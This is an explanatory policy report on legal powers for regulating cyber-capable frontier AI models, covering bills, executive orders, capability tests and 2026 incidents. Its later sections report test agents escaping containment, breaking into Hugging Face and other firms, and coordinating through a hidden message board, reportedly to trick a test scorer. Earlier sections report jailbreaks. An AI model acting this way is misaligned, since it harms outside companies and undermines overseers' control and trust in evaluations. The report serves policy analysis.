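# Legal authority for regulating cyber-capable frontier AI models

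## What is regulated and what powers a government can use

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that roughly matches or exceeds the most capable models in existence. Some frontier models can find flaws in software, write code that exploits those flaws and carry out steps of a network intrusion, all with little human help. A cyber-capable model can do this well enough to worry security agencies. Defenders use such models to find and fix flaws in their own systems, and attackers can use them to break in. Governments have therefore begun to ask for early access to these models, and in June 2026 a US government order led one developer to withdraw two of them. Whether a government may take such steps depends on the powers its legislature has given it. As of early December 2026, the US Congress was considering bills that would let officials test or block frontier models but had passed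 none.

The definition compares a model with its rivals, so the set of models it covers changes over time. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System for Frontier AI Models* (Center for American Progress, 2026) calls the term a "moving relative benchmark" and says a model can drop out of the category within a year without changing. According to the Center, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have a clear lead, while Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI also develop frontier models.

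The July version of the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, determines which models it covers by the amount of computation used in training. According to a summary from the Office of Congresswoman Trahan (2026), the threshold is more than 10²⁶ operations, counting the original training run and any later substantial modification. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), uses cyber ability instead. Officials set the threshold through a classified testing process, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models meet it.

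### From training to release

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. To train one, the developer runs huge amounts of text and code through it, and an algorithm adjusts the weights so that the network gets better at predicting what comes next. In further rounds, the model attempts tasks, such as repairing a faulty program, and the algorithm reinforces whatever led to success. The developer also trains the model to refuse some requests. The result is a file of weights, and anyone who has it can run the model, including a thief who copies it before release. The definition of catastrophic risk in the July bill text from the Office of Congresswoman Trahan includes risks that arise before release, since it covers a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model.

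A government can step in even before training ends. The same bill counts a company as a frontier developer once it starts training a large enough model. The SAFE AI Act, which two Democrats and a Republican in the House have released as a discussion draft, would go further. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that it would give new powers to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests AI models. CAISI could require companies to set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on what goes into developing them.

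Testing takes place during and after training. To measure cyber ability, testers give the model a practice network or a set of known software flaws and record how far it gets. They often switch off safeguards first, because a refusal would hide what the model can do. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that British and American government testers switched off safeguards in July 2026 on the leading US models that they compared with Moonshot's Kimi K3. A model may therefore be most dangerous during testing, before its release.

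Developers also use new models internally to write code and run experiments, sometimes well before outsiders get access. A rule that applies only at release does not cover this use. The SAFE AI draft would cover it by placing government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before both internal and external deployment.

Developers usually release a model in steps. They may first offer it to a few trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure, and then to the public through a website or a paid connection to their servers. Executive Order 14409 provides for early government access for up to 30 days before the developer plans to give the model to trusted partners. While the weights stay on computers the developer controls, it can watch for abuse, turn customers away and switch the model off. Some developers instead release open-weight models, which anyone can download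 and run. A developer can obey an order to suspend a model it hosts, but it has no way to suspend copies on other people's machines.

### Misuse, misalignment and failed containment

A cyber-capable model can do damage in three ways, and the law has to treat them differently. One is misuse, in which a person uses the model for a harmful purpose. Woodward and Rogoyski describe the first publicly reported large case, which Anthropic detected in September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group got Anthropic's coding agent to take part by presenting the work as defensive security testing. The agent then did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work against about thirty organisations. A few of the intrusions succeeded. The model also made up some of its findings, so the operators had to check them by hand.

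A model is misaligned when it pursues aims, or uses means, that its developer did not intend. Containment fails when the technical isolation around a model under test does not hold and the model reaches outside systems. Failed containment is a fault in the model's surroundings rather than in the model itself, but one incident can involve both problems. In July 2026 OpenAI ran several of its models with reduced safeguards in what it believed was an isolated test environment. The models obtained credentials, found a previously unknown software flaw and got into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download.

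Woodward and Rogoyski treat this as a failure of containment. They object to press reports that the models had "gone rogue", because this description shifts responsibility away from the people who disabled the safeguards and did not properly isolate the environment. They argue that the models followed their instructions and that nobody had reliably enforced a boundary. They are right about responsibility, but misalignment is still part of the case, because OpenAI did not intend its models to break into another company. Woodward and Rogoyski themselves write that such a system will take routes that its operator "would not have sanctioned".

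Misuse, failed containment and misalignment need different remedies. To address misuse, a government can require developers to screen customers and block harmful requests, and it can prosecute attackers. Section 4 of Executive Order 14409 directs the Attorney General to prioritize cases against anyone who uses AI to break into computers. Prosecution fits the 2025 espionage campaign far better than the Hugging Face intrusion, where no person is known to have wanted the break-in. Failed containment calls for standards on how developers isolate their tests, and inspections of that isolation. Misalignment is the hardest of the three to write a rule for, because it calls for evidence about how a model will behave when it has the chance to act against its developer's wishes.

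### Six legal powers

Governments regulate dangerous products and activities with a small number of powers, all of them familiar from ordinary life.

| Power | What it allows | Everyday example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Information duties | The government makes a company disclose or report facts | A food maker has to list the ingredients on the packet |
| Testing and inspection | Officials, or outsiders whom they approve, examine a product or a site | A health inspector checks a restaurant kitchen |
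| Licensing | The law forbids an activity until an authority approves it | Nobody may drive alone before the state issues a driving licence |
| Emergency orders | An official makes someone suspend or restrict an activity at once | A fire marshal clears an overcrowded nightclub |
| Penalties | The government punishes a breach of a rule | A driver pays a fine for speeding |
| Civil liability | An injured party sues for compensation | A customer sues the maker of a ladder that collapsed |

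American legislatures have started by requiring companies to disclose information. California, New York and Illinois have enacted frontier AI laws that focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting (American Enterprise Institute, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). A safety framework is a developer's written account of how it finds and limits severe risks from its models. Officials can learn what a company knows from these disclosures, but disclosure duties alone do not let anyone check whether the company's account is true or stop a model that looks dangerous. Checking requires a power to test models, and the federal bills differ on who should hold it. The SAFE AI draft gives the work to government evaluators, whereas the FRONTIER Act and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act rely on independent verification organisations.

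Licensing and emergency orders can both keep a model off the market. A licensing law makes the developer wait for approval, so any doubt or delay in the agency holds the model back. If the government has only an emergency power, the developer may go ahead until an official finds a danger and justifies an order. Hashim and colleagues describe the MONITOR Act as a full licensing regime. Under the SAFE AI draft, the Commerce Secretary's power to issue emergency halting orders would take effect almost immediately, while most other measures would take effect after 18 months.

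In practice, a licensing requirement can also halt access to a model immediately. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed licences before it could provide its two most advanced models to any foreign person. The company could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it disabled both models for everyone.

Penalties and civil liability apply after something has gone wrong, although the prospect of paying can make a company more careful beforehand. A company can be penalized only if it has broken a rule. Civil liability requires an injured party and a legal ground for blaming the developer, and that ground is uncertain when a model has done something nobody asked for. The SAFE AI draft is meant to resolve this uncertainty by making developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. It would also carry civil penalties,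 according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

### Statutes, rules, orders and agreements

The strength of a government's power depends on the legal instrument behind it. The highest-ranking instrument below the constitution is the statute, a law that a legislature passes. It can bind companies directly, and it lasts until the legislature repeals it or a court strikes it down. Both Congress and the American states pass statutes, and none of the three federal bills would override stronger state laws. In the European Union, the nearest equivalent is a regulation such as the AI Act, which binds companies in every member state without further national legislation.

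Congress often writes a statute in general terms and leaves an agency to fill in the details by rule, usually after the agency has published a proposal and taken comments. A valid rule binds companies much as a statute does, but only within the limits that Congress set. An agency has only the powers that a statute gives it, which lawyers call its statutory authority, and a federal court can set aside an action that goes beyond them. A company that receives an order can therefore ask which statute allows it, and the agency cannot justify the order by the seriousness of the danger alone.

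An executive order is an instruction from the president to the officials who work under him. It can tell them how to use powers they already have, but it cannot create new power over private companies. In 1952 the Supreme Court held that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills by executive order, even in wartime, because neither Congress nor the Constitution had given him that power. Orders are also easy to undo. President Biden's successor rescinded his 2023 order on AI on 20 January 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The Brennan Center concludes in *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) that only Congress can establish and fund an independent authority to test and perhaps license frontier models.

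A voluntary agreement binds a company only as far as the company consents. According to EY, the Trump administration announced on 5 May 2026 that several leading developers had agreed to give CAISI access to their models before release. In September, President Trump and the heads of leading technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside audits. Trump called it "morally binding" (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026), but a court cannot enforce a moral obligation. The accord left open whether its steps should later become law.

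Executive Order 14409 shows how these instruments fit together, and how easily people misread them. It directs agencies to design a voluntary framework for early access, and Section 3(c) says that nothing in "this section" authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. Some officials had earlier spoken of an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves medicines, and Tech Policy Press, in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, took the clause to forbid one. The Center for American Progress sees the export directive, which followed ten days later, as a "stark contradiction" of the order.

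The wording is narrower than these readings suggest. It prevents officials from using that section as a source of licensing power, and section 5 preserves any authority agencies have under other laws. The Commerce Department relied on its export control powers, so it did not need the order. Under section 5, the order also creates no right enforceable against the government, so a developer could not have sued based on section 3(c) alone.

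The framework may not be voluntary in practice. The Brennan Center concludes that a developer could apparently release a model over the government's objections, but might then face legal and financial retaliation. Two weeks after the export directive, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group at the government's request, which the Center for American Progress takes as evidence that the threat works. This case alone doesn't establish why OpenAI agreed, but it does show a drawback of informal pressure, since a company that complies with a request leaves no formal order for a judge to review.

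### Main events of 2026

- April: Anthropic previews Claude Mythos Preview, which SiliconANGLE (2026) describes as able to detect highly complicated software vulnerabilities.
- 2 June: President Trump signs Executive Order 14409, which calls for voluntary pre-release review of cyber-capable models.
- 12 June: The Commerce Department issues its export directive to Anthropic, covering the models Fable 5 and Mythos 5.
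- July: OpenAI models under test break into Hugging Face.
- 29 September: Trump and technology executives sign the voluntary White House accord.
- 16 November: California sues OpenAI, alleging, as the *Los Angeles Times* reported, that inadequate safeguards made the Hugging Face attack foreseeable.
- 19 November: Representatives Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer publish an outline of the SAFE AI Act.
- 2 December: The three representatives release the discussion draft, in an announcement that Targeted News Service carried.
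- 3 December: Senator Schiff introduces the MONITOR Act, according to his release on Targeted News Service.

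## Showing that a model poses a cyber risk

To justify examining, restricting or halting a model, a regulator needs evidence that it is dangerous. The available evidence includes tests in which models attack practice targets, flaws that models have found in real software, attacks in which spies and criminals have used models, and developers' own statements. Nearly all of it concerns what models can do. To restrict a particular model, a regulator also has to show how much the model adds to what attackers can already get elsewhere, and how much of its capability users can still access with the developer's safeguards on. There is much less published evidence on these two points.

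### Exploit-writing benchmarks

An attacker has to find a security flaw (a vulnerability) and then write code or input that takes advantage of it (an exploit). Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) treats these as separate skills. Exploit writing is easier to test, because testers can give the model a known flaw and check whether its exploit works.

ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for comparing models. Each of its 41 tasks concerns a real vulnerability in V8, the software that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser. The model gets a description of the flaw and tries to write an exploit with the usual protections on. It earns credit for each of 16 levels of control it gains. The highest is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run code of their choice on the target.

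In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests frontier models, and CAISI ran this benchmark on Moonshot's Kimi K3. CAISI (2026) published the joint assessment on 23 July, a week after the model's release and four days before Moonshot's deadline for publishing the weights. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent, ahead of the best earlier open-weight model, GLM-5.2, at 24 per cent. But it achieved arbitrary code execution on none of the 41 tasks, while the most capable models did so on an average of 20. Arbitrary code execution is the outcome that matters most to an attacker, and the overall score doesn't show that Kimi K3 never achieved it, so a regulator should also ask for the breakdown.

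The testers removed the system-level safeguards from the closed American models, while Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The assessment therefore compares what the models can do. An ordinary user of the American models would have run into the safeguards on those models, while a user of Kimi K3 could have got roughly the same results as the testers. The difference in practical risk was probably smaller than the difference in scores.

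ExploitBench was useful only briefly, because in September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 100 per cent. A perfect score can mean that a model is very capable or that it saw the answers during training. OpenAI was worried about the second possibility, so it built a new set of 20 more recently disclosed V8 flaws. Astra still did far better on these than GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from July, and it also found and exploited two unreported vulnerabilities.

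Other evaluators use targets with no known answer. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes challenges in which the model has to discover new flaws in real software and hardware. Astra solved 63 per cent of the easy challenges, 30 per cent of the medium ones and 39 per cent of the hard ones, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14, 15 and 17 per cent. Neither model solved any in the top category, "Elite". Astra did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, which suggests that the labels are a poor guide to how difficult a challenge is for a model.

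### Simulated corporate networks

A real intrusion takes many steps, and a model that writes good exploits may still fail to find its way through a network. AISI therefore builds cyber ranges, simulated networks in which a model must plan and carry out a whole attack by itself. One range, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and a path of 32 steps to full control. Kimi K3 finished the path in one of ten attempts and reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if someone directs it to and gives it initial access.

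CAISI worded this cautiously because The Last Ones is a lenient test. It has no defenders or defensive tools, it does not penalize a model for setting off an alarm, and AISI deliberately left a route to the end. Because of how Moonshot hosted the model, the testers could also run only some of their tests, and their estimate of Kimi K3's overall cyber ability rests on ExploitBench alone.

Other models have done better on the same range, and two have beaten a harder one.

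| Range | Model | Successful attempts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5, first published result | 2 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

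Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate precisely. If a model succeeds once in ten, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its true success rate runs from below 1 per cent to about 45 per cent. For six successes it runs from about 26 to 88 per cent, so the two intervals overlap. The average number of steps completed is better evidence that Kimi K3 was behind, because it also counts progress made in failed attempts. AISI's limit on how much text the models could process also matters, because performance was still rising when they reached it, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

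The newest results come from Zero Energy, a range that imitates the network of a company doing sensitive research. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that this range has stronger security and no planted way in. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it and expected it to remain unsolved for much longer than it did. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) gives the median time and cost of a successful run as 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. AISI again tested with the cyber safeguards off.

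No security team was watching Zero Energy, so the test gives no evidence on whether a model could escape notice on a live network. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that the range is smaller than most company networks and has no cloud systems or real users. AISI also mistakenly gave the models more internal access than it had intended, much as if an attacker already had a foothold. AISI calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling", which is fair as a description of the models' abilities, since they might do more with more time or better tools. But a real company may be less exposed than Zero Energy was, because the extra access and the lack of defenders made the task easier.

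Models have clearly improved quickly, however. Woodward and Rogoyski cite Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which found in March 2026 that no public model could complete a realistic simulated attack on a company. Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in April, and by November two models were solving a much harder range every time. AISI has since reported in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that Kimi K3's successor matches a leading closed model from June on three new ranges. A regulator's finding that a type of model is harmless may be out of date within months.

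### Comparisons with expert time

A success rate on a cyber range means little to a judge or minister who has never seen one, so testers often also estimate how long a human expert would need. AISI estimates about 20 hours for a range called The Last Ones. It also runs narrower tasks, at four levels of difficulty, that each test one skill. Digital Today reports that GPT-5.5 took 10 minutes 22 seconds on one of these tasks, which AISI thought might take an expert 12 hours.

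Both human figures are AISI's estimates rather than timings of experts on the same task under the same conditions. Press reports can distort such comparisons further. Thesis9 points out that some coverage of Zero Energy compared GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes, with the five months people needed to build the range, which is a different job from completing it. Cost may be more useful to a regulator than time, because an attacker who pays $168 per attempt can afford to try many targets.

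Small differences between models' scores on any of these tests deserve little weight. On AISI's hardest narrow tasks, GPT-5.5 scored 71.4 per cent and Mythos Preview 68.6 per cent. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits* quotes an AISI figure of 73 per cent for Mythos Preview on expert-level tasks, which would put it ahead of GPT-5.5. It is more significant that no model could complete such tasks before April 2025.

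### What Anthropic said Mythos could do

Tests on practice targets don't show whether a model can break software that people actually use. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) claimed on 7 April that Mythos Preview could. It reported that within a few weeks the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities unknown to the software's developers, nearly all without human guidance. They included some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, for 27 years. Another was 16 years old and was in a line of video software that automated tools had tested five million times.

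Anthropic released the model only to selected partners. Its researchers were most worried that the model could turn flaws into exploits and combine them into complete attacks, according to *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026).

Outsiders could check little of this at first. Anthropic said that over 99 per cent of the vulnerabilities were still unpatched and that publishing them would therefore have been irresponsible. It released cryptographic fingerprints for many of them, which should allow it to prove later that it had found them.

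In June Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and found a clearer advance in writing exploits than in finding vulnerabilities. It combined about fifteen exploit-writing benchmarks and estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the existing trend, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Reports of serious vulnerabilities from 21 notable organisations were 142 per cent above their 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May. However, Anthropic had promised up to $100 million in free use of the model, and earlier models might have found many of the same vulnerabilities with that much spending. In curl, a heavily audited code library that several AI scanners had reportedly already searched, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms.

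Developers' warnings about their own models also deserve some suspicion, and a regulator can rely on them with far more confidence when a government laboratory has tested the model too. Woodward and Rogoyski see alarming announcements as part of the publicity of an industry that needs enormous investment. But Anthropic gave up general sales of Mythos Preview, at least for a time, and government testers have supported the main claims. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* found a significant improvement on multi-step attacks. AISI's Zero Energy results support OpenAI's decision to rate Astra "Critical" for cyber, the top level in its safety framework. A model reaches that level if it can, for example, devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target from a general goal.

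### Attacks on real victims

The espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 is evidence of another kind, because real attackers used a model against real organisations. The targets were in technology, finance, chemicals and government, and human operators stepped in at only a few decision points. Anthropic estimated that its coding agent did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, which describes how the group divided its labour but does not measure what it gained. Woodward and Rogoyski note that independent analysts found the tools unsophisticated and largely open source, and thought the new element was the coordination and volume of attacks. Since only a few intrusions succeeded, the case is good evidence that models reduce the human work needed to run such campaigns, but weaker evidence that they make the campaigns more successful.

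More cases followed in 2026. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) cites a July ransomware operation as the first on record that a language model carried out entirely by itself.

Evidence about attacks in general has changed within weeks. In September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers were issuing patches at record rates but that attacks had not risen comparably. The situation was similar when the NCSC published its annual review on 3 November. Three weeks later, the agency reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). These reports are compatible if existing attackers are adopting AI faster than the total number of attacks is growing.

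The November report weakens the case for restricting only the newest closed models. The NCSC said none of the weaknesses involved were new. It attributed the attackers' lower costs largely to freely available attack software, combined with cheap open models or model access from illegal resellers. The resellers may well supply leading closed models, but many of these attacks apparently did not need one.

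### Separating the model from the system around it

*Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) argues that common tests overstate harm and credit models with abilities that belong to the surrounding system. It starts with the June export directive. Anthropic believed the directive was triggered by a jailbreak (a way of getting round a model's safeguards) that essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic said other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to measure how much the jailbreak added.

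The paper's first experiment concerns how testers score jailbreaks. Five copies of a very small model, with 1.2 billion weights, produced 225 attacks on each of two larger models, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. The attacks asked for explosives instructions, a phishing email or help with breaking into a computer. Each of the larger models then judged the other's answers. GPT-4o judged that 40 per cent of the attacks on Claude Sonnet 4 had succeeded, but one of the researchers read those answers and found no usable harmful content. GPT-4o had often counted well-organised refusals as compliance. The researcher's review lowered the success rate for attacks on GPT-4o only from 60.9 to 45.8 per cent.

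One person did this reading in a single pass, without logging individual decisions. Three automated graders using a published rubric also rated GPT-4o much worse, although they put Claude Sonnet 4 at 1.9 to 11.6 per cent instead of zero. The finding applies less widely than the paper's general argument. ExploitBench and the cyber ranges record what a model achieves in running software, so a refusal cannot be counted as a success. The warning is more relevant to tests of safeguards. For instance, OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5 per cent of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. A regulator would also need to know how useful the remaining answers were to an attacker.

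In the second experiment, the researchers studied the harness, the software that gives a model its instructions, tools and memory. They planted nine vulnerabilities in a small program and had the same 1.2-billion-weight model look for them. With a harness that included conventional security tools and hand-made test inputs, the system found all nine. When the researchers removed those tools and inputs, the model triggered none of the vulnerabilities and identified the right line of code for only two.

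Riegler and colleagues concede that they tuned the harness on these nine flaws over five versions. They also did not vary the size of the model, so they cannot tell whether a larger one would have needed so much help. They cite other work in which the same model passed between 20 and 80 per cent of one set of tasks, depending on the harness. There is also evidence that the model matters. Two OpenAI models solved the Zero Energy range every time and an older one never did, although AISI allows that the older one might have succeeded with more time or different prompts. Any test report that a regulator relies on should therefore state the harness, the computing budget and which safeguards were on.

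### The case for restricting models all the same

Riegler and colleagues still consider restrictions on models necessary but not sufficient. A developer's test shows only the minimum its model can do, because someone with a better harness may get more out of it. If a developer cannot know the maximum, controlling access is a sensible precaution. Restrictions also work against attackers who would ignore any duty to assess their own systems.

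Another argument is that most attackers lack the skill to build a good harness, so they depend on a strong model. Riegler and colleagues accept this for the typical attacker, but reply that the policy is mainly aimed at states and organised criminals, who do have the skill, and that anyone can copy a harness once somebody publishes it.

The benefit of a restriction then depends largely on how long it keeps an ability scarce. Riegler and colleagues point out that by 30 April, about three weeks after the Mythos announcement, AISI had found comparable abilities in GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's analysis suggests a longer lead. Some early comparisons used an older version of Mythos Preview, and others used benchmarks on which both models scored close to the maximum. On newer exploit-writing tests, the version that Anthropic gave its partners did much better than GPT-5.5. Even a few months' lead is useful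 if defenders use it to repair their software.

Anthropic has since drafted a scale that rates jailbreaks from 0 to 4, partly by how much capability they add. A jailbreak scores 0 if a publicly available tool produces an equivalent result in a reasonable time. A regulator could apply the same test to a whole model before restricting it.

### The value to defenders

Every restriction also hinders defenders. Epoch AI cites a report from the security company Palo Alto Networks that frontier models did a year's worth of penetration testing (authorised attempts to break in) in under three weeks. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that a pilot the British government ran on its own networks found hundreds of potential problems, some of them critical. The maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that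 most servers run, patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in one month.

Whether defenders will gain more than attackers is uncertain, and the NCSC's experts differ in emphasis. In its annual review, the agency expects the "structural advantage" to stay with defenders, because they own their systems and can monitor and change them. Dave Chismon, one of its chief technology officers, thinks attackers will benefit more in the short term, because autonomous defences are not yet mature enough to rely on. Happe and colleagues also expect attackers to gain at first, because attacking costs less than defending. Finding a flaw does not protect users until the software's maker issues a patch and they install it.

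Developers have tried to keep the defensive benefit by giving approved users more access than the public. Since October, Anthropic has offered security professionals three levels of access with fewer blocks on cyber work, and OpenAI runs a similar programme called Daybreak. An order that leads a developer to switch a model off for everyone, as the June directive did, also takes it away from these defenders.

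## Showing that a developer may lose control of its model

Capability tests show what a model can do when told to attack. During tests in 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google also attacked organisations that nobody had told them to attack. These incidents are the best public evidence of loss of control, which means that a developer cannot reliably limit or stop what its model does. Regulators need to know why the incidents happened, because a rule that addresses one cause may not address another.

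### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July OpenAI ran ExploitGym, a test of exploit writing, on several models with their cyber safeguards off. It launched tens of thousands of agents, copies of a model that use tools and work through a task by themselves. Each agent had to break into a target program through one specified flaw and was told that any other route would count as a failure. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart from one another and off the internet.

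Some of the tasks were probably impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model, according to OpenAI, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents later discussed among themselves. Stuck agents discovered they could leave one another messages in an internal store of software packages. Some then used flaws in that store to reach the internet.

METR, which evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI to study what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts about 1,200 agents on the message board and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95 per cent of the attackers were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and never intended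 to release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public.

METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. They had already found a way to produce the right answers without solving the tasks, but they wrongly expected the scorer to check how they got them. Of 100 agents that joined the attack at its busiest hour, 97 gave information about the scorer as a reason, and for about 60 it was the main one. Another 30 or so were mostly after solutions or other agents' work. OpenAI's report puts more weight on the search for solutions, but on both accounts the agents broke into another company to cheat on a test.

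They ran commands on 41 of the processes that handle datasets in Hugging Face's live systems, took credentials and some private data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also used a customer's application at Modal, a cloud company, and an account at a service that OpenAI has not named.

OpenAI had received several warnings. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board and noticed that agents were reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and staff traced the activity to ExploitGym but advised that there was no need to stop the run. A week later the agents' traffic crashed the package store, and responders found that someone had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI fixed the flaw responsible and resumed testing on 7 July, but by the next day agents were exploiting a different flaw. These warnings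 are relevant to California's claim, in its suit over the intrusion, that the attack was foreseeable.

Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July and announced three days later that someone had broken in. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a worried customer, to ask whether its own data was affected. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not yet know its agents were responsible. OpenAI discovered this on 20 July, while investigating an alert about its own systems, which agents had also attacked.

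METR's numbers are more reliable than its account of motives. OpenAI has said the count of agents is accurate, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, classified the motives, and METR did not have time to check the classification in detail. OpenAI also chose the dates METR could study, excluded its own safeguards and response from the review, and had the right to redact the report.

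### Anthropic's four cases

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported on 30 July that a review of 141,006 test runs had found three incidents, the earliest from April. On 9 September Anthropic disclosed a fourth, from January.

All four happened in exercises built by the same contractor, Irregular. Each model had to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a fictional target. Its instructions said that it was in a simulation with no internet access but did not say which systems were off limits. In fact, a configuration error had left the internet connection open. The models' cyber safeguards were off.

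| Model | What it did | Harm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target | It took credentials, downloaded user data and deleted records |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library for Python software | Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model entered a security company's database |
| An internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | It gained unauthorised access, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real |
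| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | It gained unauthorised access |

The first two victims that Anthropic reached had not noticed anything. Anthropic had not noticed either, and one incident went undetected for about seven months. Anthropic missed the January incident in its July search and found it only while collecting records for METR to review. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

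### Meta, Google and a government laboratory

Meta's case became public through the press. Mann, in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, reported that the company's Muse Spark 1.1 model had got into another firm and changed its internal systems. Meta confirmed on 5 August that one of its models had exploited a flaw in a third party's service. According to Shepparton News' *Meta's AI model hacked another company during testing*, Meta blamed Irregular for a configuration error that gave the model internet access. Huo (2026), in *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error*, explains that the model was told to hack test targets but hacked a real company instead. She calls Meta's statement, which did not name the victim, brief and vague. Google has confirmed a similar case. Its Gemini model hacked three companies during tests, The Indian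 Express reported in September.

The UK government's own testers at AISI also had an incident, but unlike in the others, no barrier failed. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that it tests models with some safety filters off and with access to the open internet. Between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* attributes 17 to Mythos 5 and two to GPT-5.6 Sol. The attempts failed, and AISI knows of no harm, according to the passage from its technical report that Willison (2026) quotes.

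AISI's figures are a reason to distrust low incident rates. Anthropic's first search found six harmful runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500, but many of the 141,006 may never have reached the internet. In AISI's tests, where the connection was open, 10 of 122 runs (8 per cent) included an unsanctioned action. The rates are not directly comparable because the tests used different tasks and counted different things. But an incident rate means little unless the developer also reports how many runs gave the model an opportunity to cause an incident.

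### The case for blaming containment

Woodward and Rogoyski object to the phrase "gone rogue". They also argue that much of the near-term risk comes from how organisations deploy and contain models, and that any organisation can improve its containment without owning a frontier model.

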